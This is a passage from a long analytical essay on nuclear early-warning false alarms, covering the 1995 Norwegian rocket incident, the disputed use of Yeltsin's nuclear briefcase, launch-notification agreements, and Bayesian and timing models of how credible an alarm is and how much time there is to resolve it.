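Russia could partly test the idea with its satellites, which were monitoring the American ICBM fields. Forden and colleagues argue that Russian leaders almost certainly knew that no ICBMs had taken off, and without them an attack meant to hide ICBMs makes little sense. But the satellites did not reliably cover the oceans, so Russia could not use them to rule out more Trident launches from submarines.

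### The notice that Norway sent

Norway had announced the launch five weeks earlier, in a diplomatic note of 21 December 1994 from its Foreign Ministry to the foreign missions in Oslo (text in Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2005). The note covered three rockets, one of them a Black Brant XII with "a four stage configuration", and gave coordinates for the areas where each stage would fall. The launch could take place on any day from 15 January to 10 February, between five in the morning and noon. The rocket was launched at 7:24 local time, well within those hours.

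Norway also issued a notice to airmen, or NOTAM, on the international network that airlines and air traffic controllers use. On the day, the authorities announced the time and place on marine radio and told regional air traffic control. A Russian scientist was visiting the range that morning.

Sokolov said his forces had received no information about the rocket. He was in a position to know, but also had an interest in blaming someone else. It is unclear where the letter stopped. In *NATO Expansion*, a speech to the US Senate, Roberts (1998) claimed that it "got lost in the mail", but the Washington Post article he was introducing, by David Hoffman, said it had disappeared in the Russian bureaucracy. Chatham House reports a claim that the Russian Foreign Ministry failed to pass it to the military.

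In 2005 Podvig suggested another possibility, that somebody did register the letter but, after more than 600 uneventful launches, nobody noticed that this rocket would be much bigger. By 2025 he thought it most likely that the radar operators, and perhaps their command centre too, had never received the notice, and that the rocket's size might also have contributed. Both versions are plausible, and no published Russian record shows which is right.

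The note listed the impact areas for "seagoing traffic" but gave neither the rocket's size nor the height it would reach. Norway asked the embassies to inform their national authorities but told them that no reply was necessary, so it had no way of learning that the people who most needed the message did not have it.

### What each minute of tracking added

The radar operators had to report the rocket before they could know where it was going. Nikolai Devyanin, who designed the Russian president's nuclear briefcase, told Hoffman that they were under crushing pressure. They could be reprimanded for a false alarm, but they also remembered Mathias Rust, the German teenager who flew a small plane through Soviet air defences in 1987 and landed in Red Square. If the missile was real, it could hit the submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula in five or six minutes. They reported what they knew, which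 was that an unidentified missile was heading for an unknown destination. The general on duty passed the alert upward for much the same reasons.

More information arrived as the rocket kept flying. Once a rocket's engines stop and it has left the atmosphere, gravity determines its path, so anyone who knows its position and velocity can calculate where it will land. A radar measures the position several times and works out the velocity from the change. Suppose each measurement may be wrong by a kilometre. Two measurements ten seconds apart could then give a velocity that is wrong by 0.2 kilometres a second, which over 20 minutes of coasting would shift the predicted impact point by about 240 kilometres. If the measurements are 100 seconds apart, the error falls to about 24 kilometres. These figures are invented, but they show why waiting helps even when the radar is no more accurate.

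Even a rough track should soon have shown that the rocket was heading north, so the length of the alarm is puzzling. One probable reason is that a Trident has a third stage. Operators who thought they were watching its second stage would have expected another burn, which could change the missile's course. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997), in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, add that the separating stages looked like several missiles, all of which the crews had to track.

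Fear of a blinding attack would have made the wait even longer. A warhead meant to black out radars explodes in space, so officers could not rule out such an attack from where the missile would have landed. They had to watch the rocket pass through the dangerous part of its flight without exploding.

Published accounts give very different times. The longest comes from a Russian newspaper article quoted in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), a collection of Western and Russian versions. The most dramatic account is Frontline's *a close call*, a web page for an American television documentary.

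| Account | Time given | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| President Boris Yeltsin, quoted by Higgins | Under 1 minute | The military knew the rocket's origin, speed, path and landing place. |
| Blair and colleagues | About 8 minutes | Senior officers had judged that the rocket was heading far out to sea. |
| Frontline | 8 minutes after the alarm | The objects had fallen into the sea. |
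| Forden and colleagues | About 10 minutes | The rocket was near its highest point, and the alert ended. |
| Rossiyskaya Gazeta, quoted by Russia Matters | About 30 minutes | The crisis was over. |

Yeltsin's figure is impossible because, according to Hoffman, the last engine burned out 93 seconds after launch, and nobody could have calculated the landing place before then. Frontline's version doesn't work either. The rocket flew for 23 minutes, so it could have landed eight minutes after the alarm only if the radars had taken 15 minutes to detect it. The half hour may include the time commanders took to stand down after the landing.

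Eight to ten minutes is the most believable range. A rocket on a 23-minute flight peaks after about 12 minutes, and the radars would have detected this one around the second minute, which fits ten minutes of tracking up to that point. Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015) also describes the Russians tracking the rocket until it had passed its peak. But these writers name no Russian witness or record for the timing, so even this range is uncertain.

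Eight minutes of waiting took up much of the time Russia had to respond. Blair and colleagues write that with Western submarines cruising about 3,200 kilometres from Moscow, Russian procedures allowed less than 15 minutes to detect an attack, decide what to do and send out the order. They say the officers reached their judgment just a few minutes before the deadline. According to Forden and colleagues, a Trident fired from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after radar first detected it. If the Norwegian rocket had been a Trident, it might have landed at about the time the officers finished identifying it.

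If the leaders meant to wait for nuclear explosions, as Podvig maintains, the delay mattered little, but under launch on warning it would have used up most of their time.

### Did Yeltsin use the nuclear briefcase?

The best-known part of the story is that Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase and had to decide whether to launch. The briefcase, called a Cheget, is a communications terminal that stays close to the president. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff also have one each. A Cheget can transmit permission to launch, but the General Staff controls the launch order itself.

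The claim began with Yeltsin, who told journalists during a visit to Lipetsk on 26 January that he had used his "black" suitcase for the first time the day before. He said he had contacted the defence minister and the generals instantly and followed the rocket with them "from beginning to end". He also suggested that somebody might have launched it to test Russia.

This is the nearest thing to first-hand testimony, but there are good reasons to distrust it. In the same remarks, Yeltsin made the impossible claim about knowing the landing place within a minute. The rocket had also become an international embarrassment by then. On the afternoon of the launch, the Russian news agency Interfax had reported that Russian defences had shot down an intruding rocket. It withdrew the story about an hour later, and its editor blamed a senior military source. Podvig points out that Russia had no missile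 defence in that region.

Hoffman's 1998 article gives the most detailed description of how an alarm could have reached the president. In his account, the duty general received it on a terminal called Krokus and passed it to Kavkaz, the network of cables, radio links and satellites that connects Russia's leaders in an emergency. Kavkaz then set off an alert on all three briefcases, and Yeltsin and the other two holders talked by telephone while they watched the rocket's flight on their terminals. Hoffman's main source was Devyanin, a designer who certainly understood the equipment. But Hoffman does not explain how Devyanin knew what happened that morning, and Devyanin could easily have described what the system should do rather than what it did.

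In *War Scare*, former CIA official Peter Pry called the episode "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", because no leader had before opened a nuclear briefcase in response to what looked like a real threat. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) shows how much the book relied on Yeltsin's statement and on Devyanin, who also told Pry that the duty officers had followed their instructions as they had in dozens of drills. If Yeltsin did not use the briefcase that day, Pry's ranking has little to support it.

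Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, gave a less alarming account in 1997. Russia Matters quotes him as writing that the computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and automatically activated the system up to the briefcase. In his account, officers assessed the situation within minutes and the alert level fell again. A signal could therefore have reached Yeltsin's briefcase without anyone in Moscow believing in an attack. But Sokov had left the foreign ministry in 1992, so he was not a witness either.

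Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin. He told Russia Matters in 2020 that it had probably gone no higher than the command centre of the early-warning army, and that people who knew the system had been confident the incident was not serious. In 2025 he added that no knowledgeable source without a stake in the matter had confirmed that the briefcases were used on 25 January. He also said there was some evidence that officials had demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the next day. He had earlier called it "quite plausible" that officials had staged the scene for Yeltsin.

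Podvig came to this view gradually. In 2000, with Forden and Postol, he wrote that Yeltsin had taken a direct part in assessing the alarm. In a 2005 post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, he still repeated the common belief that Yeltsin had used the briefcase, although he already thought others had "seriously exaggerated" the danger. His evidence for the demonstration is a private message that Bruce Blair sent him in 2014. Blair had written in 1997 that the briefcase was activated in earnest, so Blair may have learned something new by 2014. But other historians cannot easily check a private message, and Podvig's other informants are mostly anonymous.

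Russian newspapers offered two political motives for exaggerating the alarm. Two days after the launch, Kommersant wrote that the war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's image as a military power, and that the rocket gave Yeltsin a convenient way to remind the world of his half-forgotten nuclear briefcase. Kolesnikov's remarks support this, because he boasted to foreign observers that the tracking disproved their talk of declining readiness after Chechnya.

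The other motive came from a quarrel inside the armed forces. In 1997 Izvestia reported, citing "well-informed sources", that there had been a proposal to put the warning system under the Strategic Missile Forces. The officers who ran the system could use the rocket to show Yeltsin how important they were and delay the change. An officer from the warning station also told the paper that the crew had quickly recognised that the rocket was heading toward Spitsbergen and required no extraordinary action. These motives make it easier to believe that officials staged a scene, but they would have been equally good reasons to publicise a real one.

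It seems fairly certain that the radars raised an alarm and that word of it reached a command centre in Moscow. It is unclear whether Yeltsin learned of it while the rocket was still in the air. Podvig's doubts that he did are reasonable, since the claim rests heavily on an unreliable boast, but his case that the scene was staged is not much better documented. According to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, the details have never been officially disclosed, and the Russian military insisted that the system had stopped the alarm at the right point.

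Claims about the nuclear forces need even more caution. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that the Russians had gone on some sort of alert, though "not a full strategic alert". Blair told Hoffman that the strategic forces received a signal to raise their readiness, while Sokov wrote that the alert reportedly never reached the launch crews. Frontline says submarine commanders received orders to prepare for combat, but it names no source and gets the flight time wrong. The weakest claim is from Joseph Cirincione, an American arms-control expert, who wrote in 2013 that "we believe" senior officers advised Yeltsin to launch, but nothing in the Russian accounts supports this.

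Podvig writes that even if the briefcases did come on, Yeltsin and the military could have done no more under the standard procedure than issue the preliminary command. There is no account of them issuing it.

### Launch notification as the remedy

The obvious way to prevent such an alarm is to tell warning crews about launches beforehand. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in their capitals, with a dedicated link between them. A 1988 agreement required each country to notify the other at least 24 hours before any ICBM or SLBM launch, including where the missile would start and land. But as Chatham House notes, the agreement did not cover the Black Brant because its purpose was scientific. Norway was not a party to the agreement and had no similar centre linked to Moscow.

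Soon after the launch, a Russian deputy foreign minister and the Norwegian ambassador declared the case closed after two meetings, calling it a misunderstanding that should not happen again. Podvig writes that Norway later updated its notification procedures, but he does not describe the changes. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Norway again notified Russia in advance of a later research launch.

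In September 1998 Yeltsin and President Clinton agreed to share information from their warning systems. In 2000 the two countries signed agreements for a joint centre in Moscow, which never opened, and for a broader notification system that would include space launches. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement that began in 2002, calls for members to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, but its text does not mention sounding rockets.

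Some analysts also wanted to help Russia fill the gaps in its radar and satellite coverage. Podvig argued in 2005 that this would be a mistake, because a leader who has little faith in the warning system is less likely to launch on its warning. He summed up his view as "no system - no problem". That is a fair point, but when one strange rocket appears, better coverage would also help officers establish that nothing else is coming.

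Norway's notice covered seven hours a day for 27 days, which was too broad for a radar crew to identify a rocket from the notice alone. An attacker could also announce a research launch as cover. The safest way to use a notice is as a prediction to check against tracking data. Each minute of tracking adds to the evidence that a rocket is harmless if it left from the announced place at the announced time and is flying toward the announced impact area, but officers have good reason to worry if it departs from that path.

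As of 2026, the 1988 agreement has no expiry date. When Russia suspended the New START arms treaty in February 2023, it said it would keep sending notices under the 1988 agreement. New START, which also required launch notices, expired in February 2026. The Hague Code remains voluntary. Public notices of the kind Norway used in 1995 are still common in the same waters. *Military Muscle-Flexing as Interstate Communication* (Åtland, Nilsen and Pedersen, 2022) examines those that Russia issued for its missile launches and exercises off Norway from 2015 to 2021.

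Chatham House found that Russia and Norway still had no counterpart to the risk reduction centres. A simple improvement would be to require a reply to each launch notice from the command that runs the Russian radars. Without a reply, the range could hold the rocket until someone in Russia confirmed that the crews on duty knew about the launch.

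## How strongly an alarm should be believed

Blank radar screens, tracking data and a suspiciously small attack are all evidence about whether an alarm is real, but they are not equally strong. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, can be used to calculate how much each should change someone's mind.

The rule needs a base rate and, for each piece of evidence, a likelihood ratio. The base rate is how often attacks happen, before considering the alarm. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if there is an attack than if there isn't. A ratio of 10 makes an attack more believable, a ratio of one-tenth makes it less believable, and a ratio of 1 doesn't change the estimate.

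Officers need to know how likely an attack is when an alarm sounds. That depends partly on the base rate of attacks, which is easy to forget. If a warning system raises an alarm in 95% of attacks, it does not follow that 95% of its alarms are real.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that in calm times the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, and that the system detects 95% of attacks and produces two serious false alarms a year. The false-alarm rate has some basis in history. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses Marsh's counts of threat assessment conferences for 1977 to 1983, which show two in each of three years and none in the other four.

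About 100 attacks would occur over 100,000 calm years. The system would detect 95 of them and produce 200,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 2,100 would be real.

Now suppose a crisis so severe that the chance of an attack within the month is 10%. Over 1,200 such months, there would be 120 attacks and 200 false alarms. The system would detect 114 of the attacks, so 114 of its 314 alarms, or about 36%, would be real. An alarm would be about 760 times as likely to be real as in the previous case, with the same equipment and display.

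Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of an attack after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

By this rule, an alarm can be very strong evidence of an attack and still probably be false. At two false alarms a year, the chance of one starting in any given half hour is about 1 in 8,760. The chance of an alarm if an attack starts in that half hour is 95%, so the likelihood ratio is about 8,300. But in calm times, the odds of an attack starting in any given half hour are only about 1 to 17.5 million. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives odds of about 1 to 2,100 that the alarm is real.

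A second sensor's reading multiplies the odds by another likelihood ratio. Suppose this sensor also detects 95% of attacks and shows a false one 0.1% of the time when there is no attack. If it shows an attack too, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.001, or 950. If it is working but detects nothing, the ratio is 0.05 divided by 0.999, or about one-twentieth. In the crisis, the odds of an attack after the first alarm are 114 to 200, or 0.57 to 1. A second detection raises them to about 540 to 1, and no detection lowers them to about 0.03 to 1.

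| Evidence | Chance the alarm is real, calm | Chance the alarm is real, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| First alarm only | 1 in 2,100 | 36% |
| Second sensor agrees | 31% | 99.8% |
| Second sensor detects nothing | 1 in 42,000 | 3% |

In the calm column, an alarm is more likely to be false than real even when two good sensors agree, because an attack without a preceding crisis was so unlikely to begin with.

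### A suspiciously small attack

The number of missiles on the display can be evidence, just as a second sensor's reading can. Petrov doubted the 1983 alarm partly because it showed only five. Suppose 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The likelihood ratio is then 0.01 divided by 0.5, or one-fiftieth, and the probability that the crisis alarm is real drops from 36% to about 1%.

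The answer depends heavily on the first of those guesses. Someone who feared a small strike against the Soviet leadership might think 1 in 5 real attacks would begin this way. The ratio would then be 0.4, and the alarm would still have a 19% chance of being real.

A display full of missiles is weaker evidence of a real attack than it seems, because computers can produce a false attack of any size, as NORAD's did in November 1979 and June 1980. If 99% of real attacks and half of all false alarms are large, the likelihood ratio for a large alarm is only about 2, which raises the probability that the crisis alarm is real from 36% to 53%. Marsh wrote that a massive launch is easier to judge than a single missile because it "strongly indicates a real attack". This is reasonable if the likely causes of a false alarm are natural events or stray objects, which usually resemble a few missiles.

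### Nobody knows the base rate

These calculations rest on a guess at the chance of an attack, which is the most obvious objection to them. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) explains why the historical rate of one nuclear war in 72 years, or 1 in 72 a year, is a poor guide to that chance. The one case, the Second World War, began before any country had nuclear weapons and ended when only one had them. The danger also changes with politics from year to year, and several near misses might have gone differently. A large nuclear war might also have left few people to count it, so the survivors' history makes the risk look smaller than it was.

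The authors also note that experts disagree about how close the near misses came to war. Counting them therefore doesn't settle the question.

*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, treats probabilities as degrees of belief, which may be "fuzzy" in this case because there is so little evidence behind them. It also raises the question of how much this uncertainty should matter to a prudent decision-maker when a mistake could start a nuclear war.

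One way to handle the problem is to try several base rates. If the chance of an attack during the crisis month is 1%, the first alarm has about a 5% chance of being real. If the chance of an attack is 30%, the chance that the alarm is real rises to 63%. Two sensible officers could therefore see the same alarm and reach very different estimates. If a second sensor agrees, their estimates become 98% and more than 99.9%. If it detects nothing, they become 0.3% and 8%. Strong evidence makes the original disagreement matter much less, so it is usually better to use the minutes available for another check than to argue about the enemy's intentions.

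NORAD took the base rate into account by considering strategic intelligence, meaning reports that the enemy might be preparing for war, along with its sensor data. According to Blair's *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), it in effect gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), which quotes this passage, compares the intelligence to the starting probability in a Bayesian calculation.

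A crisis is a good reason to take an alarm more seriously, but NORAD's rule treated intelligence as if it were another detection. In the worked example, an alarm from one sensor during a severe crisis means a 36% chance of attack, which is well short of high confidence. Blair saw that tension and a single false alarm could together convince NORAD that an attack was under way.

### When sensors share a fault

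The likelihood ratio of 950 assumes that the second sensor is no more likely to err when the first has erred. If the same cause can make both err, their individual likelihood ratios cannot simply be multiplied.

Suppose that 1 in 10 false alarms comes from something that affects both sensors. The second sensor will wrongly confirm about 10% of the first sensor's false alarms instead of 0.1%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 950 to about 9. In the crisis, the chance of attack when both sensors agree drops from 99.8% to 84%. In calm times, it drops from 31% to about 0.45%. Making each sensor more reliable on its own would barely help, because almost all the remaining error comes from the shared cause.

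Marsh's reassuring estimate for the two-sensor rule also depends on false alarms being independent. Assuming one false alarm a year, Marsh calculated a chance of about 1 in 20,000 that a second would follow within 27 minutes of the first, so a double false alarm should happen roughly once in 19,500 years. If even 1 false alarm in 100 had a cause that affected both kinds of sensor, a double false alarm would happen about once a century.

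Such causes are plausible. A real rocket can show up on every working sensor, and in March 1980 Soviet training launches from the Kuril Islands led to a threat assessment conference. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that launches from there were not unusual, but that the "fan" of possible paths for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

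Shared equipment is another possible cause. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly censored 2011 US Strategic Command manual on missile warning. The manual describes one system for warning of attacks on North America and another for warning forces overseas of shorter-range missiles. The two are officially separate but use the same infrared satellites and some of the same ground equipment. If both report a launch, both reports may come from the same satellite error.

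Real sensors also disagree far more often than the example suggests. *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (Hayes, 2018) summarises a 1987 study by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, which found that conflicting sensor data were "not an aberration, but the norm", because the instruments were not precise enough or calibrated closely enough to agree. NORAD's commander expected the pictures from different sensors to differ, sometimes greatly.

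This makes a second sensor's silence less reassuring. If that sensor would miss 30% of real attacks instead of 5%, its silence lowers the probability that the crisis alarm is real only to about 15%, not 3%. Carter also warned that adding too many sensors could increase both false alarms and missed attacks. Each new sensor creates more chances for conflicting data and complicates the equipment that combines the readings, which can itself fail.

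### False-alarm rates in a crisis

The worked example raises the chance of an attack during a crisis but keeps the false-alarm rate at two a year, which is probably too optimistic. Baum and colleagues argue that high tension makes some kinds of false alarm more common and makes people more likely to believe them. If false alarms became five times as common, the crisis alarm would have only a 10% chance of being real, although the officers reading it might be more frightened.

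Several of these problems occurred together during the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States set up an emergency network of warning radars. According to Hayes's 2018 slides, which draw on Scott Sagan's research, on 28 October 1962 a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, was running a software test that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite appeared on the screen. The operators reported a missile attack to Strategic Air Command. Other radars that should have provided a check were not working, and nobody had told the operators to expect the satellite. The alarm proved false when the predicted time of impact in Florida passed without an explosion.

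The base rate had risen that week, but so had the risk of error, because people were using a hurriedly assembled network. An officer who considered only the higher base rate would have believed the alarm too strongly.

Crisis rules can also weaken the checks. Blair reported that NORAD, worried about sabotage and jamming, would treat an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack. A broken radar could then strengthen an alarm that it would have helped to disprove if it had been working and detected nothing. An attacker might disable a sensor first, but equipment also breaks down for ordinary reasons, so the likelihood ratio depends on how often ordinary failures occur.

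Barrett and colleagues describe Soviet and Russian procedures as somewhat similar. They cite a book edited by Podvig, which says Russian doctrine allows leaders to consider a first strike in a crisis if an enemy attacks key parts of the warning or command systems. An unexplained failure would not meet that condition, but in a crisis it might be hard to distinguish from an attack. The book also says radar data alone can be enough for a missile-attack signal, though the criteria for identifying a target may then be somewhat stricter and the tracking time longer. Longer tracking partly makes up for the missing satellite evidence but uses more of the decision window.

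Under the 2011 American manual, operators in the system for overseas forces must take two separate actions to send a missile report in peacetime, such as pressing the release button twice. During a crisis or war, the site commander may allow a single action. This saves time but makes an accidental report more likely when people are least inclined to dismiss one.

The false-alarm rates are also old. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the range of American rates from 1977 to 1983 still held decades later. Sensors and computers have improved since then, but there is also more for them to detect. Hayes reports that satellite crews at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado see between 6 and 20 missiles in an uneventful shift, and that combatants in recent wars have sometimes fired hundreds in a day. No public figures show how many of these detections lead to emergency conferences, so outsiders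 cannot calculate the current false-alarm rate.

Officers have very little experience of alarms in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues took one US-Russian crisis every 50 years as the most likely rate, with each lasting 13 to 30 days. If alarms arrived at a steady pace, at most about 1 in 600 would come during a crisis. The habits officers learn from alarms in calmer times may serve them badly in a crisis.

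### An attacker can imitate a false alarm

An enemy, unlike sunlight, can change its behaviour according to what officers believe. If it knows that they tend to dismiss alarms showing a small attack, it has a reason to begin with one. If it knows that they are less likely to believe an alarm in calm times, it has a reason to attack when there is no crisis. The likelihood ratios therefore depend partly on whether the attacker knows how officers use them.

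War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* argues that in the United States, the expectation of a slow build-up to war has produced a lasting disdain for the possibility of surprise attack and complacency in training warning operators. It recommends training operators for real surprise. This is good advice, but it doesn't mean that they should treat an alarm in calm times as probably real. They can think an attack very unlikely and still check every alarm carefully.

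The best protection against a disguised attack is evidence that is difficult or self-defeating to fake. An attacker could fire only five missiles to make the attack look like a false alarm, but that would leave most of the other side's forces intact. Hiding 200 launches from working infrared satellites would be much harder. Even with a clever enemy, the absence of satellite detections is therefore strong evidence that no large attack is under way, as long as officers can confirm that the satellites are working.

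### False alarms against missed attacks

The 2011 manual describes the same trade-off as Marsh. According to the manual, the rate of false reports can be adjusted, but such reports "can never be eliminated". Suppose designers lower the detection threshold so that the system detects 99% of attacks instead of 95%, but produces 20 false alarms a year instead of two. On the calm figures, the system would detect one more attack every 25,000 years and produce 450,000 more false alarms over the same period. In the crisis, the chance that an alarm is real would fall from 36% to about 6%.

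Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms but causes the system to miss more attacks. With the example's figures and no shared faults, false alarms would fall from twice a year to once in 500 years. But the system would miss nearly 10% of attacks instead of 5%, because it would miss any attack that either sensor failed to detect.

The right balance between speed and certainty depends on what people will do with the warning. For overseas forces, the manual allows more false reports in return for speed, because a short-range missile may land within minutes and a needless rush to shelter does little harm. For an attack on North America, it requires "unambiguous" warning. Hayes thinks this requirement is often misleading, since real information is usually degraded. His criticism is fair if officers take the word literally, because even excellent sensors can only show that an attack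 is more or less likely.

The same reasoning applies to each decision during an alarm. If losing the bombers would be 10,000 times as bad as starting their engines unnecessarily, it makes sense to start them even when the alarm has only a 1 in 2,100 chance of being real. Launching missiles is different because a mistake would start a nuclear war. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Thomas Schelling wanted forces that could survive an attack and so would not have to be launched "when the lights start flashing".

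### What repeated false alarms do

Each false alarm is evidence that the equipment is unreliable, so people should trust its next alarm less. Officers were right to distrust the messages caused by NORAD's faulty chip, which produced three false alarms in ten days, a rate of about 110 a year. If that rate had continued, another alarm from the same source during a calm period would have been real about once in 115,000 cases.

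They would have been wrong to also distrust the satellites and radars, which had worked correctly throughout. The danger is that people may not judge each component separately, and may instead conclude that the warning system is always wrong and check more slowly or not at all. This was probably the main risk when Brown told President Carter in June 1980 that repeated false alarms must not cause anyone to ignore a real one. Brown did not expect the alarms to stop. In another memo that year, quoted by Time, he wrote that the automated parts of the system might mislead "from time to time".

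Marsh's thesis contains a reasonable-sounding example of this mistake. If decision-makers have judged one alarm false, Marsh wrote, a second alarm "merely supports the fact that a system failure has occurred". That may be true if both come from the same faulty computer. But a second alarm from a different kind of sensor is what officers should expect in a real attack, so it should make them reconsider their first judgment. An enemy could also exploit the habit of dismissing later alarms by causing a few false ones before attacking.

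Fixing faults quickly helps prevent this kind of fatigue. Telling crews exactly which component failed also helps, because they can then stop trusting that component without losing confidence in the rest of the system.

### When doubt is justified

On the figures for calm periods, an officer who rejected every alarm without looking at the screen would be right about 2,100 times for each time he was wrong. He would also have been right in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, so correctly rejecting a false alarm is weak evidence of good judgment.

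Doubt about an alarm is justified when it rests on evidence that would probably have been different in a real attack. The officers' doubts in November 1979 and June 1980 easily meet this standard. If three independent sensors each detect 95% of attacks, the likelihood ratio when all three detect nothing is 1/8,000. That would reduce the probability of a real attack to about 1 in 14,000, even for the crisis alarm. The reduction would be smaller if the sensors shared a weakness, but at least one of them should have detected an attack by hundreds of missiles.

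Petrov's case is more mixed. The small number of missiles was real evidence of a false alarm, but its strength depended on his guess about American strategy, and he was lucky that the false attack was small.

Luck also affects whether good evidence is available. The officers in 1979 could check working satellites and radars within a minute. The operators at Moorestown may have been just as careful, but they had no other working radar to compare with their own and had to wait to see whether the predicted impact occurred.

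Nobody knows how many real attacks these people would have recognised, because there haven't been any. The nearest substitute is to show crews a realistic simulated attack without telling them it is a test. That would measure whether they believe an alarm when they should, but it would also deliberately put on their screens the kind of false data that caused the November 1979 alarm.

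## Time available against time needed to resolve an alarm

Evidence against an attack is useful only if officers receive and understand it before someone has to decide. To help judge whether time or comprehension held people back during a particular alarm, one can ask whether the outcome would have changed with more time and the same information, or with better information in the same time.

If only the first answer is yes, the limit was time. Officers might have had all the readings they needed but too few minutes to compare them. If only the second answer is yes, the limit was comprehension. Someone with nothing to check a false display against will not understand it any better after another hour. If both answers are yes, either remedy would have worked. If both are no, something else determined the outcome, such as a leader who had already decided how to respond.

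The limits on time and evidence overlap because waiting can supply information. In 1995, each minute of tracking made the Norwegian rocket's path clearer. Officers are short of time if they need extra minutes to think or finish a telephone call. But if they are waiting for a radar to detect the missiles, they lack evidence, and a sensor that supplied it sooner would help as much as a longer wait.

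Waiting long enough resolves almost any alarm. Marsh pointed out that if the system predicts an impact within 10 minutes and the officers are still conferring after 15, there was probably no launch. This is excellent evidence, but a government can use it only if it is willing to wait past the predicted impact time before responding.

### A simple model

Risk studies often compare the decision window, w, with the average resolution time, y. Barrett and colleagues assume that resolution times follow an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of resolving an alarm in the next minute is the same however long it has already lasted. The chance that an alarm is still unresolved when the window closes is then:

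exp(−w/y)

Here exp(−x) means the number 2.718 raised to the power −x.

Suppose officers need 2 minutes on average to resolve an alarm and have 6 minutes to do it. In each minute they resolve about 39% of the alarms still open, so 37% are unresolved after 2 minutes, 14% after 4 and 5% after 6. If the window doubles to 12 minutes, 5% of that 5%, or 0.25%, are unresolved at the end. Halving the average resolution time to 1 minute instead has the same effect.

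The formula depends only on the ratio of the window, w, to the average resolution time, y. A 6-minute window with a 2-minute average leaves as many alarms unresolved as a 24-minute window with an 8-minute average.

When alarms are frequent, at least one is more likely to outlast the decision window, even if only a small percentage do. NORAD held 78 conferences on possible threats in 1979. At that rate, a 30-day crisis would contain about 6.4 alarms. If 5% of alarms outlast the window, the expected number left unresolved is 0.32, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.32), or about 27%. The table repeats the calculation for other ratios.

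| Average resolution times that fit in the window (w/y) | Alarms still unresolved when it closes | Chance of at least one in a 30-day crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 91% |
| 2 | 14% | 58% |
| 3 | 5% | 27% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 11% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 1.6% |

The last column also assumes that alarms arrive independently and at a steady rate, but they sometimes come in clusters, like the three that NORAD's faulty chip caused in ten days.

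### Three estimates of the risk

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled the steps from a warning to a launch. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless their country adopted launch on warning, and they cited evidence that both superpowers expected to adopt it in a serious crisis. They used NORAD's false alarm data to estimate that, under this policy, there would be about a 50% chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger a nuclear attack during a lengthy crisis.

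The simple model can produce a similar figure from ordinary-looking inputs. With a 6-minute window, an average resolution time of 2 minutes and NORAD's 1980 count of 149 alarms, the chance of at least one unresolved alarm in a 30-day crisis is 46%. With the 1983 count of 255, it is 65%. It is harder to estimate the chance that an unresolved alarm would lead to a launch.

Marsh had already criticised this step in 1985, in response to an earlier paper by two of the three authors, Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey. Their 1984 paper counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, and treated retaliation as automatic if an alarm outlasted the last moment for launching. Marsh objected that NORAD used "false alarm" only for a false display of missiles heading for defended territory. Staff settled the other cases by routine procedures before anyone senior had to make a decision. For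 1983, the broad definition gives 255 false alarms, while a count of threat assessment conferences gives none.

Marsh was right that most of these conferences did not come close to a launch decision. But the broader count is more reasonable for a crisis. According to Blair, NORAD would then have treated an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack. A minor problem that staff would patiently investigate in peacetime could become serious in a crisis simply by lasting too long.

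Marsh's main calculation used only the threat assessment conferences, of which there were six in six years. Under launch on warning, where one kind of sensor is enough, the expected wait for an accidental nuclear war could therefore be as short as one year. Marsh called this a lower bound because the alarm would also have to last long enough and convince the President. Requiring two kinds of sensor raised the wait to at least 19,467 years for an ICBM alarm and about 58,400 for an SLBM alarm, if the two sensors' false alarms are independent.

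The one-year figure has a different problem. Marsh defined launch on warning as firing after the sensor site had confirmed the threat, but also wrote that the sites had detected nothing in any of the six cases. If so, none of the cases would have met the condition for a launch.

Marsh's description of the cases was also partly wrong. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* confirms that in October 1979 the Mount Hebo radar itself registered an SLBM, and that the March 1980 conference concerned real Soviet missiles. Only the other two conferences of those years began with errors in NORAD's computers. Alarms that a sensor site would have confirmed probably occurred less than once a year, but some did occur.

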